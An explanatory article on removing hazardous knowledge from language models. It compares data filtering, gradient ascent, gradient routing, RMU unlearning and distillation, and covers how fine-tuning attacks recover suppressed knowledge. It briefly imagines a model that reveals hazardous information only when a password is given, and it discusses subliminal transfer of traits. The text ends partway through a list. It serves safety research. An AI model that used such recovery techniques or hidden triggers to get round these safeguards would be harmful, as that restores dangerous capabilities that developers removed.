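# Suppressing Gradients or Deleting Data: Two Ways to Keep Capabilities Out of Language Models

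## How training data changes a model, and where a developer can intervene

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developer trained it on. Training on a large part of the public internet gives a model a working knowledge of medicine, French and tax law. It can also give the model knowledge that the developer would rather leave out, such as the parts of virology that would help someone build a biological weapon. To keep a subject out, developers can broadly either delete the documents about it before training, or train on those documents but change how they affect the model's internal numbers. Most experiments on either approach use small models and harmless stand-in subjects, such as medicine or Spanish.

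### Parameters, loss and gradients

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter or a weight. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran their main experiment on a model with 254 million parameters, which is orders of magnitude smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each prediction draws on a great many parameters at once, so no single parameter holds a fact. The same parameter also contributes to predictions about many subjects, which is why removing one subject tends to disturb others.

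A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. The average loss over many medical articles shows how well the model predicts medical writing, and researchers often use it as a rough measure of medical knowledge.

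The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. If the number is positive, lowering the parameter slightly would improve the prediction. In an optimizer step, the training program moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the distance.

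Pretraining is the first stage, in which a developer repeats such steps over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues training that model on a much smaller and more specific collection of text. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, so anyone with a copy of the parameters and enough computing power can keep training the model on whatever text they choose.

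### Why leave a capability out

Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful purposes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability that helps one user cure a disease can help another make one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. More recently, the developer Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had sought help from its Claude model with work that could also have served a biological weapons programme (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

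A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse such requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Most of these controls disappear when the company publishes the model's parameters for download, which makes the model "open-weight". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer cannot take such a release back. They add that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered copy for users who don't know how to do it themselves. The stakes are fairly high because advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to an estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

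Developers who release parameters therefore have to consider what a model could do after somebody else has modified it. Before measuring the risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, 2025). Intervening during pretraining is attractive because, as Tse and colleagues put it, a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. The user could still teach the model the capability from scratch, given the right text and enough computing power. Leaving knowledge out makes it harder to obtain, but how much harder varies considerably between methods.

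Researchers call the subject that the model should lack the forget domain, and everything that it should still know the retain domain. The boundary between them is rarely clear. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as the forget domain and closely tracked biology, which belongs to the retain domain but shares much of its content with medicine. A single document can also contain material from both domains. For example, an article on the history of a city may contain two paragraphs about an epidemic, and a program that sorts whole articles by topic will put those paragraphs in the retain domain.

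### One rule for every method

Deletion, down-weighting, gradient ascent and gradient routing are all settings of a single update rule:

> new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × the sum over examples of w × (m ⊙ gradient)

Each training example has a number w that sets how much it counts. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per parameter, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The example does not change any parameter whose entry in m is zero.

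With w = 1 and a mask of all ones, the rule is ordinary training. With w = 0, the example drops out of the sum and has no effect on the parameters in that step. An example can be as small as one token. In a procedure they call loss masking, Rathi and Radford set the loss on individual medical tokens to zero but left those tokens in the input as context for the words that followed. Deleting a whole document also removes it from the input, so the developer can use the saved computation on other text.

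Values of w between 0 and 1 reduce an example's influence without eliminating it. When w is negative, the step reverses direction and makes the model worse at predicting the text. This is called gradient ascent. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters medical text out of the pretraining data, then inserts occasional ascent steps on medical documents into an otherwise normal training run.

With a mask, a developer can leave w at 1 and choose which parameters learn from an example. In gradient routing, the developer reserves some parameters for the forget domain and gives forget-domain examples a mask that is zero everywhere else. The model still learns the subject in full, but what it learns from those examples goes into the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets these parameters to zero, a step called ablation. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024)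 introduced the method, and the removable modules of Roland and colleagues are a later form of it. Researchers can also use a mask to study models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies the mask for anywhere from none to all of the training steps, producing six models in which biology is separate from other knowledge to different degrees.

The rule simplifies real training. It describes stochastic gradient descent, the plainest optimizer, whereas most developers use a refinement such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. With such an optimizer, halving w may not halve the movement. Because recent gradients affect each step, Glarou and Jaggi keep separate running averages for ordinary steps and ascent steps, so that the two interact only through the parameters. The 0/1 mask is closest to the version of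 routing by Shilov and colleagues, who compute the whole gradient and then zero the unwanted entries. Cloud and colleagues instead block gradients at the network's activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. They also allow mask values other than 0 and 1, including negative ones, which amounts to routing and ascent in the same step.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters. All text uses the first, the shared parameter, which starts at 1.00. The second is dedicated to the forget domain and starts at 0.50. One forget-domain example produces a gradient of (0.4, 0.6), and the learning rate is 0.1.

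| Method | w | m | Change | Parameters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.04, −0.06) | (0.96, 0.44) |
| Deletion | 0 | any | (0, 0) | (1.00, 0.50) |
| Down-weighting by half | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (−0.02, −0.03) | (0.98, 0.47) |
| Gradient ascent | −1 | (1, 1) | (+0.04, +0.06) | (1.04, 0.56) |
| Gradient routing | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −0.06) | (1.00, 0.44) |
| Routing, then ablation | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −0.50) in total | (1.00, 0) |

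For small steps, the change in the loss is approximately the sum of each parameter's change times its gradient entry. Ordinary training lowers the forget-domain loss by 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.052. Ascent raises it by the same amount. Routing lowers it by 0.036, all through the dedicated parameter, and ablation then removes that parameter's contribution.

Routing with ablation imitates deletion in that both leave the shared parameter at 1.00. The match is exact only for a single step. Over a long run, the dedicated parameter affects predictions, so later examples produce different gradients on the shared parameter than they would have without the forget-domain text. Ablation also discards the dedicated parameter's starting value of 0.50 and anything else it had learned. Cloud and colleagues repair such damage with very brief fine-tuning on retain-domain text.

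Side effects on the retain domain come through the shared parameter. Suppose that retain-domain text has a gradient of 0.5 there, so that lowering the parameter would help both domains. Ordinary training on the forget-domain example then also lowers the retain-domain loss by about 0.02. Deletion and routing lose that benefit, while ascent instead raises the retain-domain loss by the same amount. Ascent would help the retain domain if the two gradients had opposite signs, but for closely related subjects such as medicine and biology, the signs probably match more often than not.

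### Changing a model that already has the knowledge

Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model a little further so that it no longer shows knowledge of the forget domain. The idea first became popular as a response to privacy law, when people wanted companies to remove particular records from trained systems, and researchers later extended it to whole subjects. Its main advantage is that the developer does not have to repeat pretraining. The simplest version uses the update rule unchanged, with a negative w on forget-domain text and a positive w on retain-domain text. Other versions keep the optimizer step but replace the next-token loss with a different quantity.

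Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the version that most later studies use for comparison. It works on the activations at a chosen layer. Before unlearning begins, the developer draws a random direction u and picks a scale c. Fine-tuning then minimises

> ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of a frozen copy of the original, and α for the importance of the second term. The first term, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, pushes the model's internal representation of forget-domain text towards the random vector. The second holds retain-domain text where it was; *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as pulling those representations back to the reference model's. Later layers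 then receive scrambled input whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An early version of the method replaced the random vector with the difference between the activations for a prompt about being a novice and a prompt about being an expert. This version cut a seven-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Performance dropped sharply in subjects close to the forget domain, such as introductory virology and computer security.

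Those scores show that the model stopped giving correct answers. Li and colleagues also argued that the knowledge was not just hidden, because simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could hardly recover the answers either. But later work found that fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge in many unlearned models, and Tse and colleagues conclude from such results that unlearning techniques hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

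A model can give wrong answers about a subject when the knowledge is absent, either because the model never learned it or because ablation removed the parameters that held it. It can give the same wrong answers when the knowledge is latent, meaning that the parameters still encode it but some other change keeps it from reaching the output. Training against a subject risks leaving the knowledge latent. The speaker in *Gradient Routing*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that penalising a model for correct predictions on certain text can leave the capability intact and only keep it from surfacing in those situations. Deletion avoids this risk, but it depends on finding the relevant text, and routing depends on the knowledge being in the parameters that the developer later removes. A high loss on the forget domain does not show, for any of these methods, whether the knowledge is absent or latent.

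## What it means for knowledge to be absent

A model can also lack the knowledge and be unusually slow to learn it, because forget-domain text changes its parameters very little. From outside, this third state looks the same as absent or latent knowledge. The differences matter to anyone who publishes a model's parameters. Someone who downloads a model with latent knowledge needs only a way to bring it out, but they would have to teach absent knowledge from scratch, which takes even more training if the model is slow to learn.

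### Zero information about the answer

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines absence using a fact that nobody could guess, which is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. In an imagined second world, it was founded in 1949 and every document gives that date. A developer there trains a model and then unlearns the date in exactly the same way as a developer in our world. If the unlearning works, the final parameters in the two worlds may still differ by chance, because training involves random choices, but nobody should be able to tell from the parameters which world a model came from.

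In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the parameters after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the fact if and only if

> I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that the two years are equally likely beforehand, so that learning the answer is worth one bit. If even the best way of reading the parameters gives the right year only half the time, the mutual information is zero. If some way of reading them gives the right year nine times in ten, whichever year is true, the mutual information is at least 0.53 bits.

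The definition covers every way of reading the parameters, including ways nobody has thought of yet. It also requires the model's answers to be uninformative, not just wrong, so gradient ascent can fail to remove a fact. A model that reliably answers "1949" because its developer trained it against "1948" still carries the full bit, since anyone who knows about the training can reverse the answer. In the discussion under his post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* (2024), Roger considers a model in which a developer has replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could recover the facts by swapping the answers back.

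Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model with basic knowledge of history can rule out that the World Health Organization is a million years old, even if it was trained on no text about the organisation. With this restriction, the definition is easy to apply to dates and names but harder to apply to skills. Someone who can program in one language can guess a good deal about another, so "zero information about programming" is hard to define.

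### Fine-tuning on some facts to recover others

Nobody can retrain a large model in thousands of imaginary worlds to calculate the mutual information. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack instead:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that are independent, so that learning some of them gives no help with the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
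4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers in T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V, which the fine-tuning did not include.

The facts include Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man coming out in 1980. Training on the first doesn't help the model infer the second, so if it can date Pac-Man after step 4, the year must have come from its own parameters. Fine-tuning on T weakens the model's general tendency to withhold or scramble answers, and this carries over to V because the developer applied the same unlearning to both.

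The attacker may use T and the parameters in any way. Deeb and Roger therefore describe the ideal unlearning method as the one that minimises accuracy on V after the best possible attack. A single failed attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent, because one successful attack would show that it was latent.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters, using four sets of facts:

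| Facts | Where the model learned them | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Pretraining | Dates of major 20th-century events |
| MMLU | Pretraining | Exam questions, in ten groups of subjects with little overlap |
| WMDP-Deduped | Pretraining | 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, chosen to share little information |
| Random Birthdays | Fine-tuning | Invented names with random years of birth |

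For each set, T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the measurement used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed just by suppressing one phrasing. Deeb and Roger tried three methods: gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other text; RMU; and training on random incorrect answers. They tuned each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

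They then calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For example, if the original model reaches 80% and the unlearned model 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. On all three sets of facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. A model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, or a recovery rate of about 31% in the example.

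Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years facts until the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, but fine-tuning on T still restored much of the accuracy on V. The need to preserve other abilities therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove the facts.

Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%, not far above chance. An early version of the paper reported that the attack recovered these facts too. After a reviewer's question, the researchers found that some invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and removing the duplicates changed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that later training can easily reverse. If so, unlearning studies that first teach a model invented facts will overestimate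 how well the methods work on knowledge from pretraining. A commenter on Roger's post suggested instead that random facts are easier to remove because the model memorises each one in isolation. Roger replied that exact years should then also be easier to remove than exam knowledge, and they weren't. The researchers tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so the reason for the difference is still uncertain.

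The exception at least shows that the test doesn't always classify knowledge as latent. Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test misses knowledge that is still present, using facts they had hidden themselves. They taught a model a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, with other birthdays as the retain set. The first half still held the facts, but accuracy on them had dropped from 98% to 35%. Fine-tuning on T raised it to 83%.

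The test can still miss latent knowledge. If an unlearning method suppressed each fact through a separate mechanism, undoing the suppression for T would not undo it for V. Roger describes a more worrying case in which the model produces the hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted fine-tuning, the knowledge would appear to be gone under the test, but anyone with the password could still obtain it. Roger considers strong resistance to fine-tuning unlikely, and the test relies on that assumption.

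An attack may also teach the model what it appears to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues say in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which could make successful unlearning look like a failure. Deeb and Roger controlled for this directly in one case by taking a model that had never seen the birthdays and fine-tuning it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, only a little above guessing.

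Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, avoided most of the difficulty by fine-tuning on ordinary web text unrelated to the forget domain. In one of their experiments, RMU cut an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 71.0% to 10.8%. This was below the 25% expected from guessing because the model often gave no usable answer. The most effective of their alternative prompts, which put five answered questions on elementary mathematics before the real one, raised accuracy only to 21.3%, so the model would have looked fairly secure to someone who tested it only with prompts. But 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the web text raised accuracy to 72.0%, slightly above the original score. General web text teaches little biology, so nearly all of this knowledge must have been latent.

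### Why relearning speed needs a comparison

Many researchers use a simpler test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget domain and count how many steps or examples it needs to regain its former accuracy. Fast recovery suggests the knowledge was latent. The test matches what an attacker would do, and it works for skills as well as isolated facts.

Relearning time lacks a baseline, as Deeb and Roger argue. If a model regains its accuracy after 200 steps, the knowledge may have been hidden, or 200 steps may be the normal time that a model of this size needs to learn the subject from scratch. Unlike mutual information, relearning time has no value that corresponds to absence. It also changes with the learning rate, the number of examples in each step, and how closely the training text resembles the test.

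A method can also do well on this measure by obstructing fine-tuning while leaving the knowledge in place. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text so that further training has less to build on. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on a model that RepNoise's developers had supplied, and reached the same accuracy on V as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Roger also reports that another defence withstood the kind of fine-tuning its designers had anticipated but failed against a different common kind.

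When developers optimise directly for slow relearning, it is no longer strong evidence that the information is gone. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) maximises the delay before an image classifier relearns the forgotten data. It also examines separately how the size of the training steps affects the delay score. A long delay is still useful if it makes an attack take more work.

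A model that never trained on the forget domain supplies the missing baseline. The researcher gives both models the same fine-tuning and compares the results. *SHRED* (2026) contains a small example. SHRED is an unlearning method that trains a model on an edited version of its own predictions. In the test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the same 40 examples and measured how much its score on questions about the forget set rose:

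| Model | Rise in score | Rise beyond that of the never-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught the forget set | 0.05 | 0 |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

NPO and RMU both scored near zero before the attack. The 40 examples explain a rise of only about 0.05, so the rest must come from something in the parameters. By this measure, SHRED removed most but not all of the advantage.

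The comparison also makes the third state visible. A model that learns the forget domain more slowly than the never-taught model has acquired some resistance to learning it. Whether the knowledge is also absent has to come from a different test, because an obstructed model with latent knowledge can produce the same slow curve:

| State | Accuracy on V after training on T | Relearning speed |
|---|---|---|
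| Absent | Near guessing | Like a never-taught model |
| Latent | Near the original model's | Usually faster |
| Latent, with fine-tuning obstructed | High once the attacker finds settings that work | Slower until then |
| Absent and slow to learn | Near guessing | Slower |

Fast relearning is not perfect evidence of latent knowledge either. A commenter on Roger's post imagined a tool that cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model but left a "hole" of the same shape. The model might then relearn the facts after a little training on the books, even though they had been removed. Roger answered that such a hole would not be reassuring, since an attacker or the model itself might infer the missing facts from its shape. His reply makes sense for security, and it also fits the definition, because if the hole's shape depends on the facts, the parameters still carry information about them.

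The main drawback of the never-taught model is that a developer has to filter the data and repeat pretraining to get one, which is the expense that post-hoc unlearning is supposed to avoid. Most of the careful comparisons therefore use small models.

### The compute ratio

A difference in loss is hard to interpret on its own. Models improve quickly at the start of training and very slowly near the end, so a gap of 0.1 can represent a few minutes of training or several weeks. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They train an unfiltered baseline on all the data, fit a smooth curve to its loss on the forget domain over time, and find the point at which the baseline had the same loss as the model they are testing. The compute ratio is

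> compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) ÷ s(final loss of the baseline)

where s(loss) is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach that loss.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology text after s steps is 2.0 + 20/√s, so its final loss is 2.20. A filtered model has a virology loss of 2.40, which the baseline reached after 2,500 steps, so the filtered model's compute ratio is 0.25. A model with a loss of 2.25 is only 0.05 above the baseline's final loss, but its compute ratio is 0.64 because the baseline reached 2.25 after 6,400 steps.

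The ratio measures performance, so it does not by itself show that knowledge is absent. RMU can push a model's ratio close to zero while the knowledge remains latent. Roland and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio again after adversarial fine-tuning. In their experiments with realistic subjects, this attack had a budget of about half a million tokens of forget-domain text. Continuing the example, suppose an unlearned model also starts at a loss of 2.40. If the attack lowers its loss to 2.25 but the filtered model's only to 2.36, their ratios become 0.64 and 0.31. The gap is evidence of latent knowledge in the unlearned model.

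The ideal ratio for the forget domain is in principle 0, but even perfect deletion rarely achieves it. Roland and colleagues trained 26-million-parameter models on short children's stories and treated several story topics as forget domains. A model trained without the stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on them. It had learned grammar, characters and plots from the other stories, and these are most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline. Their removable-module method scored 0.61 on the same topic. On alien encounters, a topic the developer kept, both approaches scored 0.99. A ratio of 0.65 can therefore mean that the knowledge is absent when the forget domain closely resembles the rest of the data, but a filtered model is needed to establish this.

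### Imitating a model that never learned the subject

Post-hoc unlearning usually aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget domain. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested what would happen if a method achieved this aim perfectly.

For one version of the experiment, they trained two language models with 100 million parameters each. The first read a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. The second read only the English, so that Korean was the forget domain and the second model was never taught it. They then used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

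> Σ p(token) × log[p(token) ÷ q(token)]

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It equals zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Lee and colleagues used the never-taught model as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a new network with random parameters. They trained both students on English and Korean text until their divergence from the teacher was close to zero, so the bilingual model was then as bad at Korean as a model that had never been trained on it. Next, they fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They repeated this attack with ten learning rates and kept the best result for the attacker at each point.

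The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly. The student that started from random parameters learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the never-taught teacher. A second version of the experiment used 300-million-parameter models, with addition and subtraction as the retain domain and multiplication and division as the forget domain, and it showed the same pattern. Three models with nearly identical outputs differed sharply in how easily they could learn the missing ability.

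This can happen in a toy network whose output is a × b × input, where the missing skill requires a large output. In a model with latent knowledge, a = 5 and b = 0. In a never-taught model, a = 0.1 and b = 0. Both models output zero for every input, so asking them questions cannot distinguish them. When fine-tuning begins, the gradient on b is proportional to a, and the effect of each change in b on the output is also proportional to a. The first small step therefore moves the output of the model with latent knowledge 2,500 times as far. Further imitation training would not remove the difference, because changing a slightly has no effect on the output while b is zero, so the gradient on a is also zero.

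Real networks are much more complicated, but Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, offers a similar explanation in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). In Lee's account, pretraining builds structures that support many abilities at once. Unlearning mostly disconnects the unwanted ability from the output, and the easiest path for later training is to reconnect it. Lee concludes that robust post-hoc unlearning with little compute may be impossible in ordinary networks. This conclusion goes further than the experiments, which cover small models and a handful of methods, and Lee acknowledges having no formal argument for the underlying assumption. There is stronger support for the narrower result that even a perfect match to a never-taught model's outputs does not show that the knowledge is absent.

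### Distilling a suppressed model into a new one

The result with the randomly initialized student suggests a way to make unlearning more robust. If latent knowledge remains in the old parameters, a developer could suppress it with little compute and then train a new network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. In practice, developers don't have a teacher that never learned the knowledge, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They call this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill.

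They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-domain text. In the language experiment, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gradient difference drove the Korean loss to 35, far worse than guessing. For the unlearning step, the developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. For the distillation, the new network reads all the original pretraining text, without labels, and learns to match the suppressed teacher's probabilities.

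In both experiments and with all three methods, the distilled students relearned the forget domain more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the student regained the missing skill more easily. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for maximum entropy, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%, compared with 80%.

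These results rely on relearning curves because a skill such as Korean doesn't divide neatly into independent facts for a T and V test. The never-taught model is the baseline for interpreting those curves. In a discussion of the work, Lee noted that this model reached about 50% on the forbidden arithmetic under the same attack. Without that baseline, a distilled model that reached 50% would have looked like a failure.

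The protection is expensive. Lee and colleagues gave each distilled student as many training steps as its original had received in pretraining, so the procedure costs about as much as training the model again. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for everyday use would pay much less extra. For other cases, they developed a cheaper variant called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. Instead of starting from a completely random network, it damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

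> new parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise

The mixing coefficient α sets how much the old network's parameters shrink, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0.6, a parameter of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 before the noise is added. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one, its teacher, until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or has gone through the pretraining data once.

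Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took longer. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. Roger was disappointed that closing half the gap in robustness between plain unlearning and data filtering took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. He had hoped for near-complete robustness at 1%. Addie Foote, the paper's second author, agreed that adding the noise more selectively might help, but cautioned against treating the percentages as fixed because companies may have more efficient ways to distil.

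The method has had less success on a realistic subject. Lee and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning under the seven kinds of attack they tried, but it also lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge by 4.88 percentage points on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The team had to keep the damage small (α = 0.25) because they had enough compute for only 300 million tokens of repair training, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. At α = 0.6, the general-knowledge score fell from 55% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which seems plausible, but their experiments did not show that stronger damage works on a model of this size.

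### What a teacher's probabilities can pass on

One objection is that a teacher may pass on more than its visible answers. In distillation, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including those the teacher would almost never output. A post by the same team, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gives the example of a company with data centres in two towns, one of them secret. The developer removes every sentence about the secret location from the distillation text but leaves a harmless sentence about the other data centre. At the point in that sentence where the town's name comes up, a teacher that has learned both locations gives a high probability to both names, so the student learns the secret location too.

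The team saw this kind of leakage in experiments with simple stories. They trained a small model to lose the ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a smaller one, which easily relearned the ability under attack. In another preliminary experiment, they removed the forget-domain text from the distillation data without first suppressing the teacher, and the student still performed well on the forget domain. The same approach worked for Korean and English, where the contexts hardly overlap. Hazardous biology is probably closer to the story case, because it shares much of its vocabulary and context with harmless biology.

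Changing the teacher's predictions therefore matters more than choosing what text the student reads, but the teacher must lose the forbidden knowledge without losing too much else. A weakly suppressed teacher leaks that knowledge to the student. Roger suspects that RMU is vulnerable to this because the model may produce noise when it detects the forbidden subject and the original probabilities everywhere else. Foote thought the small differences on harmless text might matter, but the team had not tested this. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling from a model damaged by gradient ascent gave poor unlearning and a large loss of general knowledge. Copying only the teacher's behaviour on the forget set worked better, but still less well than the paper's own method, which uses a different teacher.

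A stranger possibility is that apparently unrelated data carries hidden signals. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through text that has nothing to do with the trait. For example, a model fine-tuned to prefer owls can write lists of numbers that make another model prefer owls. The usual explanation, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises it, is that a student whose starting parameters are close enough to its teacher's will acquire the teacher's trait, because training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters closer to the teacher's. In *Bitter Lessons*, Lee used this theory to explain why a fresh student does not acquire its teacher's latent knowledge, writing that transmission fails when the starting parameters differ.

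Two papers from October 2026 complicate that account. In the first, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and trained students on number lists that the teachers had written. They counted the students whose preference rose above that of every comparison student, and measured the increase among those students:

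| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting parameters. It is usually much weaker, but this is not guaranteed, since the largest single increase in the last row was 61.1 points.

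The second paper shows that more than simple preferences can pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary skill that took 50,000 examples to learn. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's continuations of word lists and answers to unrelated requests, with all digits and task-related words removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This happened only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, and the predictions of a student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation.

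Neither paper reproduces the conditions of Unlearn-and-Distill. Their teachers displayed the trait or skill when prompted, which an unlearned teacher does not do. Their students had also been pretrained, while the new network in Unlearn-and-Distill starts from random parameters. The relearning curves in the Korean and arithmetic experiments measure transfer more directly, and where the students' curves stayed close to the never-taught model's, little can have transferred. But Lee and colleagues distil with full probabilities, the kind of signal that transferred the new skill in *Beyond Owls*, so starting from random parameters reduces the risk without ruling it out.

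UNDO has less protection from this route because its student begins as a damaged copy of its teacher. At the setting used for the WMDP questions, each parameter keeps three quarters of its value, so the old structure may survive the damage. The student also starts near the teacher, where the theory of subliminal learning predicts the strongest transfer. A relearning test would measure both effects together, and Lee and colleagues did not measure them separately.

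## Deleting documents and tokens before training

The never-taught models in these comparisons are a baseline for judging other methods, but a developer can also build one to release. Document filtering deletes whole documents about the forget domain, while token filtering acts on single words or word pieces and leaves the rest of the document in place. Either way, the developer has to sort an enormous amount of text by subject before training, so the sorting has to be efficient.

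### A blocklist and a classifier

The most detailed public account of document filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. Their forget domain was biology that could help someone towards a biological weapon, as measured by the WMDP biology questions. They filtered in three steps:

1. Build a blocklist. A large language model read 15,231 scientific papers from the forget domain and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The researchers kept a term only if forget-domain papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.
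2. Search every training document for these terms, and keep any document that contains fewer than two.
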